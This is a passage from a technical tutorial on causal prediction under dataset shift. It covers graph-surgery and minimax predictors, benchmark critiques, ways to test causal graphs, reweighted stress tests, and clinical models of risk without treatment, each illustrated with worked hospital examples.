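If Z is 0, then W must equal T, so the label is known. If Z is 1, the surgery formula weighs the two possibilities by 1/2 and 1, which gives a probability of 1/3 that T equals W. Let a be the share of cases in which W equals T. Half of these cases have Z = 1 and a squared error of (2/3)², and the cases in which W differs from T have an error of (1/3)². The Brier score of surgery is therefore

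a · ½ · 4/9 + (1 − a) · 1/9 = (1 + a)/9

This reaches 0.222 when W always equals T. A predictor that assigns some other probability r to "T equals W" when Z is 1 has a score of

a · ½ · (1 − r)² + (1 − a) · r²

The score does not depend on a when ½(1 − r)² = r², which gives r = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The score is then about 0.172 in every environment. This predictor is minimax because no other predictor does better in the environment where a is about 0.586.

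| Share of cases with W = T | Surgery | Minimax |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.111 | 0.172 |
| 50% | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| 100% | 0.222 | 0.172 |

Surgery has the lower error when W equals T in fewer than about 54% of cases. An analyst who expects W and T to differ often should therefore prefer surgery, even though its worst-case error is higher.

The example comes from van Ommen's *Robust Causal Domain Adaptation in a Simple Diagnostic Setting* (2019), which treats prediction as a game. An adversary chooses the mechanism of the mutable variable to maximise the error, and the predictor tries to minimise it. The minimax loss in the paper is 6 − 4√2, or 0.343, which is twice 0.172 because it adds the squared errors for both values of the label.

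The best strategy also depends on how the user measures error. When Z is 1, the minimax predictor assigns "T equals W" a probability of 0.382 for the log loss and 0.414 for the Brier score. The log-loss version has a log loss of 0.481 everywhere, while surgery's reaches 0.549. Surgery uses the same formula for every measure of error.

### Checking the front-door claim

The 2019 paper mainly illustrates the second condition with the front-door graph from the stroke example. It states that surgery is optimal among all predictors for that graph. The earlier front-door numbers contradict this, and the calculation is short enough to repeat by hand.

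In that example, half of the patients are frail, and blood pressure is high in 80% of patients without the drug and 20% of patients with it. The risk of a stroke is 90% for patients who are frail and have high blood pressure, 50% for patients with only one of these conditions, and 10% for patients with neither. The surgery estimator predicts a risk of 70% for patients with high blood pressure and 30% for patients with normal blood pressure.

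Now take a hospital that gives the drug to every frail patient and to nobody else. Among its patients with high blood pressure, 80% are not frail, so their stroke rate is

0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.58

Surgery predicts 0.70 for them, and its mean squared error is

0.58 · (1 − 0.70)² + 0.42 · 0.70² = 0.258

By symmetry, patients with normal blood pressure have a stroke rate of 0.42, and the error for them is also 0.258. Predicting 50% for every patient would give an error of 0.25 at every hospital, so the surgery predictor can't be minimax here.

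A predictor that uses 0.58 and 0.42 in place of 0.70 and 0.30 has an even lower error, 0.58 · 0.42 = 0.244. This hospital is also the worst one for that predictor, because as many of its patients as possible are in the two groups with a 50% risk, for whom both predictors have the highest error. No other predictor that uses only blood pressure has a lower worst-case error.

| Predictor | Source | Deployment | Worst case |
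|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional on blood pressure (0.796 and 0.204) | 0.162 | 0.276 | 0.290 |
| Surgery (0.70 and 0.30) | 0.172 | 0.248 | 0.258 |
| Cautious predictor (0.58 and 0.42) | 0.209 | 0.240 | 0.244 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The proof contains a mistake near its end. It starts from any hospital and constructs a second one where the drug is equally common but prescribing ignores frailty. No predictor has a lower error at the second hospital than the surgery predictor. The next step wrongly equates the surgery predictor's error at the second hospital with its error at the first. If the two were equal, no other predictor could have a lower worst-case error.

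To calculate the error at the first hospital, the analyst has to average over the patients who are actually there, whose distribution is P(Z) · P(T | Z). The derivation arrives instead at

P(Z) · Σ_m P(m) · P(T | Z, m),

in which the interventional distribution has taken the place of P(T | Z). The last lines treat the two expressions as equal. At the hospital above, P(T=1 | Z=1) is 0.58 and the interventional version is 0.70. If the step were valid, surgery would have an error of 0.70 · 0.30 = 0.21 at every hospital, which is well below the true worst case of 0.258.

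The theorem assumes continuous variables, but the example still counts against it, because adding a little noise to each variable would make the example continuous and hardly change the errors.

The claim does hold if the hidden influence is additive and the remaining noise is independent of everything else. Suppose the label is a continuous measure of disability after a stroke, with

T = g(Z) + h(U) + e,

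where U is frailty and e is the noise. Surgery predicts g(Z) plus the average of h(U). Its error is therefore the variance of h(U) plus the variance of e, neither of which depends on prescribing. At a hospital where prescribing ignores frailty, no other predictor can do better, so surgery is minimax.

In the yes-or-no example, frailty also adds a fixed 40 percentage points to the risk of a stroke. But the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on its probability. It is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and 0.09 at a risk of 10% or 90%. Prescribing habits change how many patients are in each group, which changes surgery's error.

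### Simulations and bike rentals

In their 2019 paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues ran simulations on a linear aspirin graph, for which surgery's error is constant in theory. In each of the 500 runs, they tested the predictors in 100 new environments with different prescribing habits. Ordinary regression had the lowest error close to the training environments, but its error grew quickly further away. Surgery's error stayed flat, and it was lower than the error from predicting the average label because surgery still used chest pain.

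In a second simulation, the strength of smoking's effect on cancer varied instead. Surgery's error was again nearly constant, and ordinary regression again did best close to the training environments. Predicting the average was no longer stable, and its error also grew quickly.

The method worked in these tests as expected from the algebra, but the first test used very large shifts. Smoking's effect on aspirin use was drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in training, but ranged from −100 to 100 in testing. Most test environments were therefore far outside the training data, which favours stable methods. On the other hand, surgery used only 1,000 patients from one environment, while the other methods used 10,000 from ten.

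The bike rental data give a less favourable picture. They contain 17,379 hourly records over two years. For each year, Subbaswamy and colleagues held out one season and trained on the other three. They compared surgery with ordinary regression, with the search for a stable subset from Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, and with anchor regression, a method that guards against shifts only up to a chosen size. The table gives mean squared errors for the square root of the hourly count, averaged over 20 random samples:

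| Held-out season | Ordinary | Anchor | Subset search | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
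| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests and the highest in two. Its average error was 34.7, compared with 33.9 for ordinary regression and 33.5 for anchor regression. Its highest error, 54.8, was also the highest in the table, so it did not improve the worst case in these data either.

The paper points out that surgery tended to beat ordinary regression in the third and fourth seasons, where ordinary regression had a high error. It did so in three of those four tests, and the exception is the test where surgery scored 54.8. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these data. The assumed graph allows the weather to change between seasons but not people's response to it. If people cycle for different reasons in summer and winter, the surgery formula would not be stable either.

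### Changing how doctors order a blood test

The 2022 study used real patient data and simulated the shift, so the assumed graph was correct about what changed. The data covered 278,947 hospital visits that began in the emergency department, about 2% of which involved sepsis. The features were age, gender, vital signs and lactate, a blood substance doctors often measure when they suspect sepsis. Lactate results were missing for 89% of visits, so whether a doctor had ordered the test was a strong clue about sepsis.

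Subbaswamy and colleagues treated the ordering of lactate tests as mutable and compared four logistic regressions. The first was an ordinary model that used every feature. The second, a stable conditional model, left out lactate and the record of whether a doctor had ordered the test. The third, a surgery model, used all the features with inverse-probability weights. They trained the fourth, a minimax model, by alternately finding the ordering policy that was worst for the current model and adjusting the model to do better under that policy.

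They then reweighted the test patients to imitate 100 hospitals with different ordering policies. At some, doctors ordered the test much more often for patients with sepsis, and at others much less often. All three stable models had lower Brier scores than the ordinary one when the link between sepsis and testing was weak or reversed.

The minimax model had the best worst-case Brier score, and its score was almost the same at every simulated hospital. But its worst case was only slightly better than surgery's, and surgery improved noticeably where doctors tested patients with sepsis more often. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that surgery might be the better choice on average. When they measured log loss instead, surgery did better than the minimax model throughout, as one would expect if the minimax solution depends on the measure of error.

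The minimax model was also harder to train. Its result was sensitive to the training step size, which had to be tuned, while the surgery model needed only one set of weights and an ordinary regression.

Like the 2018 sepsis experiment, this one measures the benefit when a chosen shift occurs, but it can't show how often that shift occurs in practice.

### Do stable predictors help on real data?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven benchmark datasets that each contained several environments. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the methods designed to work in new environments.

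In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) made the strongest case against causal predictors. They studied 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural division into environments. One task was to predict diabetes in racial groups absent from the training data.

For each task, they chose a small set of features that almost certainly cause the label, and a wider set that arguably do. They trained about 42,000 models on the different feature sets. In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new ones, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The drop in accuracy from the training environments to the new ones was no smaller for models that used the causal features, and in seven tasks it was significantly larger.

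Nastl and Hardt also tried adding features that the label causes, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task. This improved accuracy in new environments for all five tasks that had such features. Training methods designed to find causal relations did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

This is partly because the causal features carried little information. In two of the hospital tasks, the stricter set contained 5 of the 7,491 features. In seven of the 16 tasks, models using the stricter set mostly predicted the more common label.

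The study doesn't test graph surgery or counterfactual normalization. In the aspirin example, a predictor that uses only the causes of the label would have no features. Graph surgery does better because it keeps chest pain, an effect of the label.

Another of their tests is more relevant to whether any stable conditional would help. They drew 500 random subsets of features for each task and looked for one that clearly beat the full set in new environments. They found such subsets in only one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. All of these subsets left out the skill that the question tested, even though it clearly affects the answer. This suggests that in most of the tasks, the shifts were too mild for dropping features to help. Surgery might still have helped, because it changes how the model uses a feature without dropping it, but the results give no evidence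 that it would have.

Nastl and Hardt suggest one theoretical reason for their findings. If each environment is a reweighted version of the others, the best classifier in one is also the best in the rest. This is true when the weights depend only on the features. In the aspirin example, the weights also depend on whether a patient has cancer, and the best yes-or-no prediction changes for two of the four groups of patients. The argument therefore covers environments that contain different mixes of people, but not environments where the relationship between a feature and the outcome changes.

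They claim that the assumptions of causal prediction rarely hold in data of this kind, though they do not dispute the theory itself. They say its supporters should produce real benchmarks where their methods succeed, and suggest two candidates, predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical record system.

### Which benchmarks contain the relevant shifts

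Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the features Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal were often unstable. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model, several of these features, such as race in the income prediction task, had some of the largest changes in their relation to the label, while many non-causal features had almost none. Either the causal features were misclassified or hidden confounders affected them, and in both cases they would fail the stability test.

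This reply is persuasive about what the study measured, since a feature can cause the label and still be unstable. But the reply also supports Nastl and Hardt's practical point. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner and still chose features that turned out to be unstable, so an analyst who draws a selection diagram from similar knowledge could make the same mistakes.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data with one causal feature and several others, and multiplied the others' combined effect in the equation for the label by a number s. They trained linear regressions on data with s = 1. The regression that used all the features did better than the one that used only the causal feature when s stayed at 1, but worse when s became −1.

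If the other features have a mean of zero, are independent of the causal one and contribute a variance of V when s is 1, the full model's extra error is (1 − s)²V and the causal model's is s²V. The full model is therefore better whenever s is above 1/2, so leaving out the unstable features helps only when their relation to the label has lost more than half its strength or reversed.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) derives a similar condition for choosing benchmarks. A dataset reliably tests causal methods if the non-causal correlations reverse in the new environment or become weak enough relative to the noise. The paper also shows that in such datasets, models that are more accurate in the training environment are not consistently more accurate in the new one.

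In many popular benchmarks, the two kinds of accuracy instead rise together, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) attributes this pattern, and the success of ordinary training, to datasets that lack harmful shifts in misleading correlations. On this view, the benchmarks can't show whether a method protects against such shifts.

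If researchers keep only the datasets where misleading correlations reverse, that selection almost guarantees that stable methods will look good. The filtered benchmarks can show which method copes best with a reversal, but a hospital also needs to know how likely a reversal is. The unfiltered benchmarks are better evidence about that.

Average performance over all the people in a new environment can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a method that searches the test data for coherent groups in which "accuracy on the line" fails, meaning that higher accuracy in the original environment no longer goes with higher accuracy in the new one. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article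 from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, describes a comparison of chest X-ray models in which some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second, even though their average performance there was high.

This is good evidence that a high average does not rule out harm from misleading correlations. It is weaker evidence about how common the harm is, because the method is designed to find the groups where the usual pattern fails. It also does not show that a stable predictor would have done better for those patients.

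Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) accept in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that ordinary training frequently beats stable predictors on realistic benchmarks, and they give two reasons. The source data often don't show which features are stable, and a predictor that uses only stable features may be weak in the environment where it is deployed. They then ask how much causal knowledge helps when a few labelled cases from that environment are available.

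One of their examples is a model for skin cancer. The causes of the cancer are stable, and one symptom is known to differ between populations with different skin tones. The analyst doesn't know whether a second symptom differs too, so they fit two models to the source data, one that uses only the causes and one that adds the second symptom. They then use the labelled cases from the new population to choose between the models.

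For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues proved that the number of labelled cases needed to reliably pick the best candidate is inversely proportional to the difference in error between it and the others. Halving the difference doubles the number of cases any method needs. Simply comparing the candidates' errors on the new cases may require far more, because the number can grow with the inverse square of the difference. Kostin and colleagues' method, which combines the candidates in several rounds, avoids this.

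They also showed that, in linear models, large changes in the mechanisms create large differences between the candidates. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the shift is large, which is also when a few labelled cases are enough to identify the best candidate. When the shift is small, the candidates are hard to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one reduces accuracy only slightly.

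## Checking the graph and the predictor before use

A surgery estimator is stable only if its selection diagram is correct. One missing arrow can remove the guarantee of stability, and sometimes the error can't be detected from the source data.

### A missing arrow in the aspirin example

Suppose smoking also causes chest pain through heart disease, raising the probability of chest pain by 10 percentage points whether or not the patient has cancer or takes aspirin. The graph then needs an arrow K → C. Smoking is now a hidden common cause of all three recorded variables, so aspirin is in the same confounded component as its effect, chest pain. The identification algorithm can't remove aspirin, and P(T | C, do(A)) is no longer identifiable.

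An analyst who doesn't know about the arrow would still calculate P(T) · P(C | T, A). But the second factor is now an average over smokers and non-smokers,

P(C | T, A) = Σ_K P(K | T, A) · P(C | T, A, K),

and prescribing habits determine the mix. Among aspirin users without cancer, 75% smoke at the source hospital and 4% at the deployment hospital. The probability of chest pain therefore differs too:

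| | Source | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, aspirin | 0.498 | 0.444 |
| Cancer, no aspirin | 0.844 | 0.898 |
| No cancer, aspirin | 0.125 | 0.054 |
| No cancer, no aspirin | 0.204 | 0.275 |

For a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, the formula gives a risk of 0.727 with source data and 0.847 with deployment data. The correct interventional risk is 0.813 in both settings, but computing it requires knowing who smokes. The formula fitted to source data is closer to the true deployment risk (0.612) than an ordinary model fitted to the same data (0.876), but this is no longer guaranteed.

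No amount of source data can reveal the mistake. The original graph has an edge between every pair of recorded variables, so it implies no independences and can reproduce any distribution of T, A and C. The analyst would estimate the pain probabilities in the first column.

Data from a second hospital can reveal the missing arrow, because the two columns would be identical if the original graph were correct. With 1,000 labelled patients from each hospital, the columns would differ by about 2.6 standard errors for aspirin users without cancer. This check works only if the hospitals prescribe differently. Otherwise, the columns would match despite the missing arrow.

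### Independences that the graph implies

Larger graphs are often testable with source data alone. Take the earlier example in which a drug M lowers blood pressure B, high blood pressure damages the arteries (D), and damaged arteries cause strokes T:

M → B → D → T, with M ↔ B and B ↔ T

This graph implies that drug use and arterial damage are independent given blood pressure. If drug use still helps to predict the damage once blood pressure is known, the graph is wrong. The drug might protect the arteries directly, for instance.

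A graph can imply far more independences than anyone could test, but most follow from a few others. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with seven recorded variables and 753 implied independences, of which only five need testing. The usual shortcut is to condition on each variable's parents, which is impossible if some parents are hidden. The paper's algorithm instead uses sets of variables connected by two-headed arrows. It finds each new test quickly, although the number of tests can grow exponentially with the size of the largest confounded component.

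If two-headed arrows connect every pair of variables, the graph has no testable implications. Adding these arrows wherever there is doubt therefore makes a graph harder to refute and leaves fewer predictors identifiable.

A graph can pass every test and still be wrong, because different graphs can imply the same independences. For the same reason, learning the graph from data usually leaves several candidates. *I-SPEC* accepts an interventional distribution only if it is identifiable in every candidate.

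### Constraints that appear only after an intervention

In the graph above, drug use and strokes remain dependent whichever features the analyst conditions on. But if someone set the amount of arterial damage from outside, drug use would no longer carry any information about strokes. This implies that

Σ_b P(b | m) · P(T | m, b, d)

has the same value for patients with and without the drug. Such a restriction is called a Verma constraint. A direct effect of the drug on strokes would generally break it. *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (2013) gives a systematic procedure for finding these constraints, but leaves open whether it finds all of them.

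The three-variable front-door graph implies no constraint of either kind. Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022), in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, make it testable by adding an "anchor", a variable related to the treatment but not caused by it. In one version of the test, the analyst weights each patient by the inverse probability of their value of the intermediate variable, given the treatment and the anchor. If the front-door assumptions hold and the anchor has no direct link to the outcome, the anchor should not help predict the outcome in the weighted data.

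One test of this kind used data from the Framingham heart study, with smoking as the treatment, high blood pressure as the intermediate variable, heart disease as the outcome and past high blood pressure as the anchor. It found no evidence against the graph (p = 0.5). This is weak support, since smoking also damages the heart in ways that don't involve blood pressure, and the test may have missed them. If the anchor affects the outcome directly, the constraint breaks and the graph can fail the test, but the treatment's effect may still be identifiable.

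In the front-door stroke example, the hospital can serve as the anchor because it influences who gets the drug but has no other connection to strokes. The Verma constraint then requires the front-door formula to give the same answer at every hospital, as it did earlier (0.70 at both hospitals).

### Comparing factors between hospitals or years

Which quantities to compare depends on the formula. In the front-door graph, the analyst should compare the result of the whole formula, because prescribing habits can change both of its factors. In the aspirin example, P(T) and P(C | T, A) should each stay the same, and the pattern of changes helps to show which arrow is missing:

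| Missing arrow | P(T) | P(C given T, A) | What is still stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer → aspirin | Same | Same | The surgery estimator |
| Aspirin → cancer | Changes | Same | The predictor that sets the label |
| Smoking → chest pain | Same | Changes | The overall cancer rate |

A change in P(C | T, A) can also have other explanations. If the second hospital used stronger tablets, it would change only for aspirin users. In the example with the missing arrow, it changes for non-users as well.

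Records from one hospital before and after a new prescribing guideline can be used instead of records from two hospitals. When there are many variables, *I-SPEC* automates part of the search for mechanisms that may have changed. It pools the datasets, adds a variable indicating the environment, and learns a graph that includes it. The variables that may be direct effects of the indicator are the ones whose mechanisms may have changed.

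### Disputed arrows

If experts disagree about an arrow, the analyst should repeat the identification step with and without it. Some disputed arrows don't change the result. For example, doctors might prescribe aspirin for the early symptoms of cancer, which would add an arrow from cancer to aspirin but leave the surgery formula the same.

If the arrow makes the predictor unidentifiable, the analyst can assume a range of strengths for the arrow and calculate how far off the predictions would be at each. For an aspirin user with chest pain, the source formula's prediction is about 5 percentage points too low if smoking raises the probability of pain by 5 points, and about 9 points too low if smoking raises it by 10. Whether an error of that size is acceptable depends on the decision the prediction will inform.

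### Mechanisms missing from the list

Comparing hospitals can only reveal changes that have already happened at one of them. To find mechanisms that nobody has listed, the analyst can go through the variables one at a time and ask what produces each value and what could change it, such as a guideline, a staffing decision, a new device or a billing code. But each mechanism added to the list restricts what the predictor can use. If the way chest pain arises or gets recorded can also change, S points at C as well. Surgery then has to set both aspirin use and chest pain, which leaves the overall cancer rate as the only available prediction.

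### Stress tests with reweighted data

A stress test estimates how well a finished predictor would do if a chosen mechanism changed, without new data. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, divide the variables into the mutable ones W, a set Z whose distribution stays fixed, and the rest. To replace P(W | Z) with a new distribution Q(W | Z), the analyst gives each held-out patient the weight

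Q(w | z) / P(w | z)

and takes the weighted average of the predictor's errors. This imitates a change of mechanism only if Z includes the right variables. If there are no hidden confounders, Z can be all the variables that W does not affect. Otherwise, it has to include the other members of W's confounded component and the recorded parents of every member.

In the original aspirin example, W is aspirin use and Z is the label, so the weight is Q(a | t) / P(a | t). To imitate the deployment hospital, the weights are:

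| Patient | P(a given t), source | Q(a given t), deployment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, aspirin | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Cancer, no aspirin | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| No cancer, aspirin | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.33 |
| No cancer, no aspirin | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.43 |

With these weights, the source data give Brier scores of 0.289 for the ordinary predictor and 0.163 for the surgery predictor, the same as at the deployment hospital.

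The method from Subbaswamy and colleagues looks for the worst case among all shifts up to a chosen size, so the analyst doesn't have to choose Q in advance. The analyst picks a proportion, such as 40%, and the method finds the 40% of patients with the highest expected error, while keeping the distribution of Z the same as in the full data. No patient then has a weight above 1/0.4 = 2.5.

They checked the method on a sepsis model from a hospital where doctors ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital, where the rate was 23%, the model's accuracy was close to the worst case the method had estimated for a shift of that size. However, accuracy is a crude measure here, because a model that never predicted sepsis would be right about 98% of the time.

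Stress tests have three main limits:

- *Overlap.* As with training weights, rare kinds of patients make the estimates imprecise, and missing kinds can't be tested at all. Emergency department records, for example, can't show how a model would do in intensive care.
- *The graph.* The weights leave P(C | T, A) at its source value. If smoking also causes pain, as in the example above, the test gives surgery a Brier score of 0.160 at the deployment hospital, and the real score is 0.142. If smoking instead made pain less likely, the test would be too optimistic.
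- *Impossible shifts.* A search over every Q(A | T) includes a hospital that gives aspirin to all cancer patients and nobody else. Doctors who respond only to smoking could not produce that pattern, so the worst case may be too pessimistic.

### Why ordinary held-out accuracy misleads

In the aspirin example, the ordinary predictor performs better than the surgery predictor on held-out source data. The surgery predictor also looks badly calibrated on these data, because it predicts an 84% risk of cancer for aspirin users with chest pain, while 93% of them have cancer.

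That mismatch is expected. To check for a fitting error, the analyst should apply the training weights, P(t) · P(a) / P(t, a), to the held-out data. After weighting, about 84% of this group should have cancer. This check does not test whether the graph is correct.

A simulation from Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, shows how large the problem can be. A treatment lowers the outcome by 3 units, about half of the people take it, and the goal is to predict the outcome without it. One regression ignores treatment. The other gives weight only to untreated people, in inverse proportion to their probability of being untreated. The mean squared errors are:

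| Model | On the actual records | If nobody took the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Weighted regression | 5.5 | 1.0 |

The weighted model is almost perfect for its purpose, because noise alone produces an error of 1.0. (The printed equations give the noise a larger variance, but these results imply a variance of 1.) On the actual records, its predictions are 3 units too high for the half who took the treatment. This adds 0.5 · 9 = 4.5 to its error and makes it look like the worse model.

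### Clinical models of risk without treatment

Doctors deciding whether to treat a patient often want to know the patient's risk without treatment. This is also an interventional prediction, but here the intervention is a real option for the patient. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual models don't provide this prediction.

One common approach is to include treatment as a feature. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, a New Zealand model called PREDICT gives an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. This is probably because doctors prescribe the medication to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include. The lower prediction is therefore not a reason to stop the medication.

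Fitting the model only to untreated patients has the same problem, because they differ from those doctors chose to treat. A model that ignores treatment predicts risk under current care. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, may rate some people as low risk because similar people later started taking statins.

Testing such a model is also difficult, because the records don't show what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. Checking the model only on untreated patients gives the wrong answer, as an invented example shows. Half of the patients are frail. Without treatment, 40% of frail patients and 10% of the others would have a stroke. Doctors treat 80% of the frail and 20% of the others, so only a fifth of untreated patients are frail. A model that correctly predicts 40% and 10% has a Brier score of

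0.2 · 0.24 + 0.8 · 0.09 = 0.12

among untreated patients. If nobody took the treatment, its score would be 0.5 · 0.24 + 0.5 · 0.09 = 0.165. The analyst can recover this number by weighting each untreated patient by 1 / P(untreated | frailty), which is 5 for frail patients and 1.25 for the others.

Boyer and colleagues show that this kind of weighting gives a valid estimate even if the prediction model is wrong. The method requires that the test data include every common cause of treatment and outcome, that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated, and that the model for the weights is correct. The prediction model doesn't need all those common causes as features.

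One study compared two models of cardiovascular risk without statins. The ordinary model had the lower squared error on the actual records (0.069, against 0.072), but the model designed for risk without statins had the lower estimated error for a statin-free population (0.087, against 0.090). The second difference is smaller than the standard errors. Three ways of estimating the designed model's statin-free error gave results from 0.085 to 0.099, which suggests that at least one of the component models was wrong.

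Patients often start or stop treatment during follow-up. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, handle this by ending a patient's follow-up when the patient departs from the treatment plan under study, and weighting the remaining patients by the inverse probability of having kept to the plan, given their medical history up to that time. In 58 of 64 comparisons from simulations designed to break one of the method's assumptions, it was still less biased than checking only the patients who followed the plan.

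They also applied the method to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The models ranked patients fairly well by risk without a transplant (concordance of 0.749, where 0.5 is chance) but only slightly better than chance by risk with one (0.561). This difference matters for allocating organs, and an ordinary accuracy figure would not have shown it.

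Weighting fails if almost nobody followed the plan. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that its data supported neither overlap nor the absence of hidden confounding, both of which weighting requires. Its main tests instead assumed that the model's estimated treatment effects were correct, so the evaluation is partly circular. In such cases, a randomized trial may be the only convincing test.

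### Common problems and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The data contradict an implied independence | A missing arrow or hidden confounder | Correct the graph and repeat the identification step |
| The label's overall rate differs between hospitals | The label's mechanism, or an unrecorded cause of it, has changed | Record the cause, or use a predictor that sets the label |
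| A feature's distribution given its recorded causes differs between hospitals | A hidden confounder, or a mutable mechanism missing from the list | Record the confounder, or leave the feature out |
| Surgery does worse than an ordinary model on source data | Expected, because surgery ignores the unstable link | Compare the two in stress tests |
| Surgery is miscalibrated even in weighted source data | A poor fit or wrong weights | Try a more flexible model and check the weights |
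| A stress test gives a very wide range of error | Too few patients of some kind | Test a smaller shift or collect more varied data |
| Error at a new hospital exceeds the estimated worst case | A larger shift than the test covered, or a change outside the graph's assumptions | Label some of the new records and compare each factor |
| A model predicts higher risk with an effective treatment than without it | Sicker patients get the treatment | Record the reasons for treatment, or use trial data |
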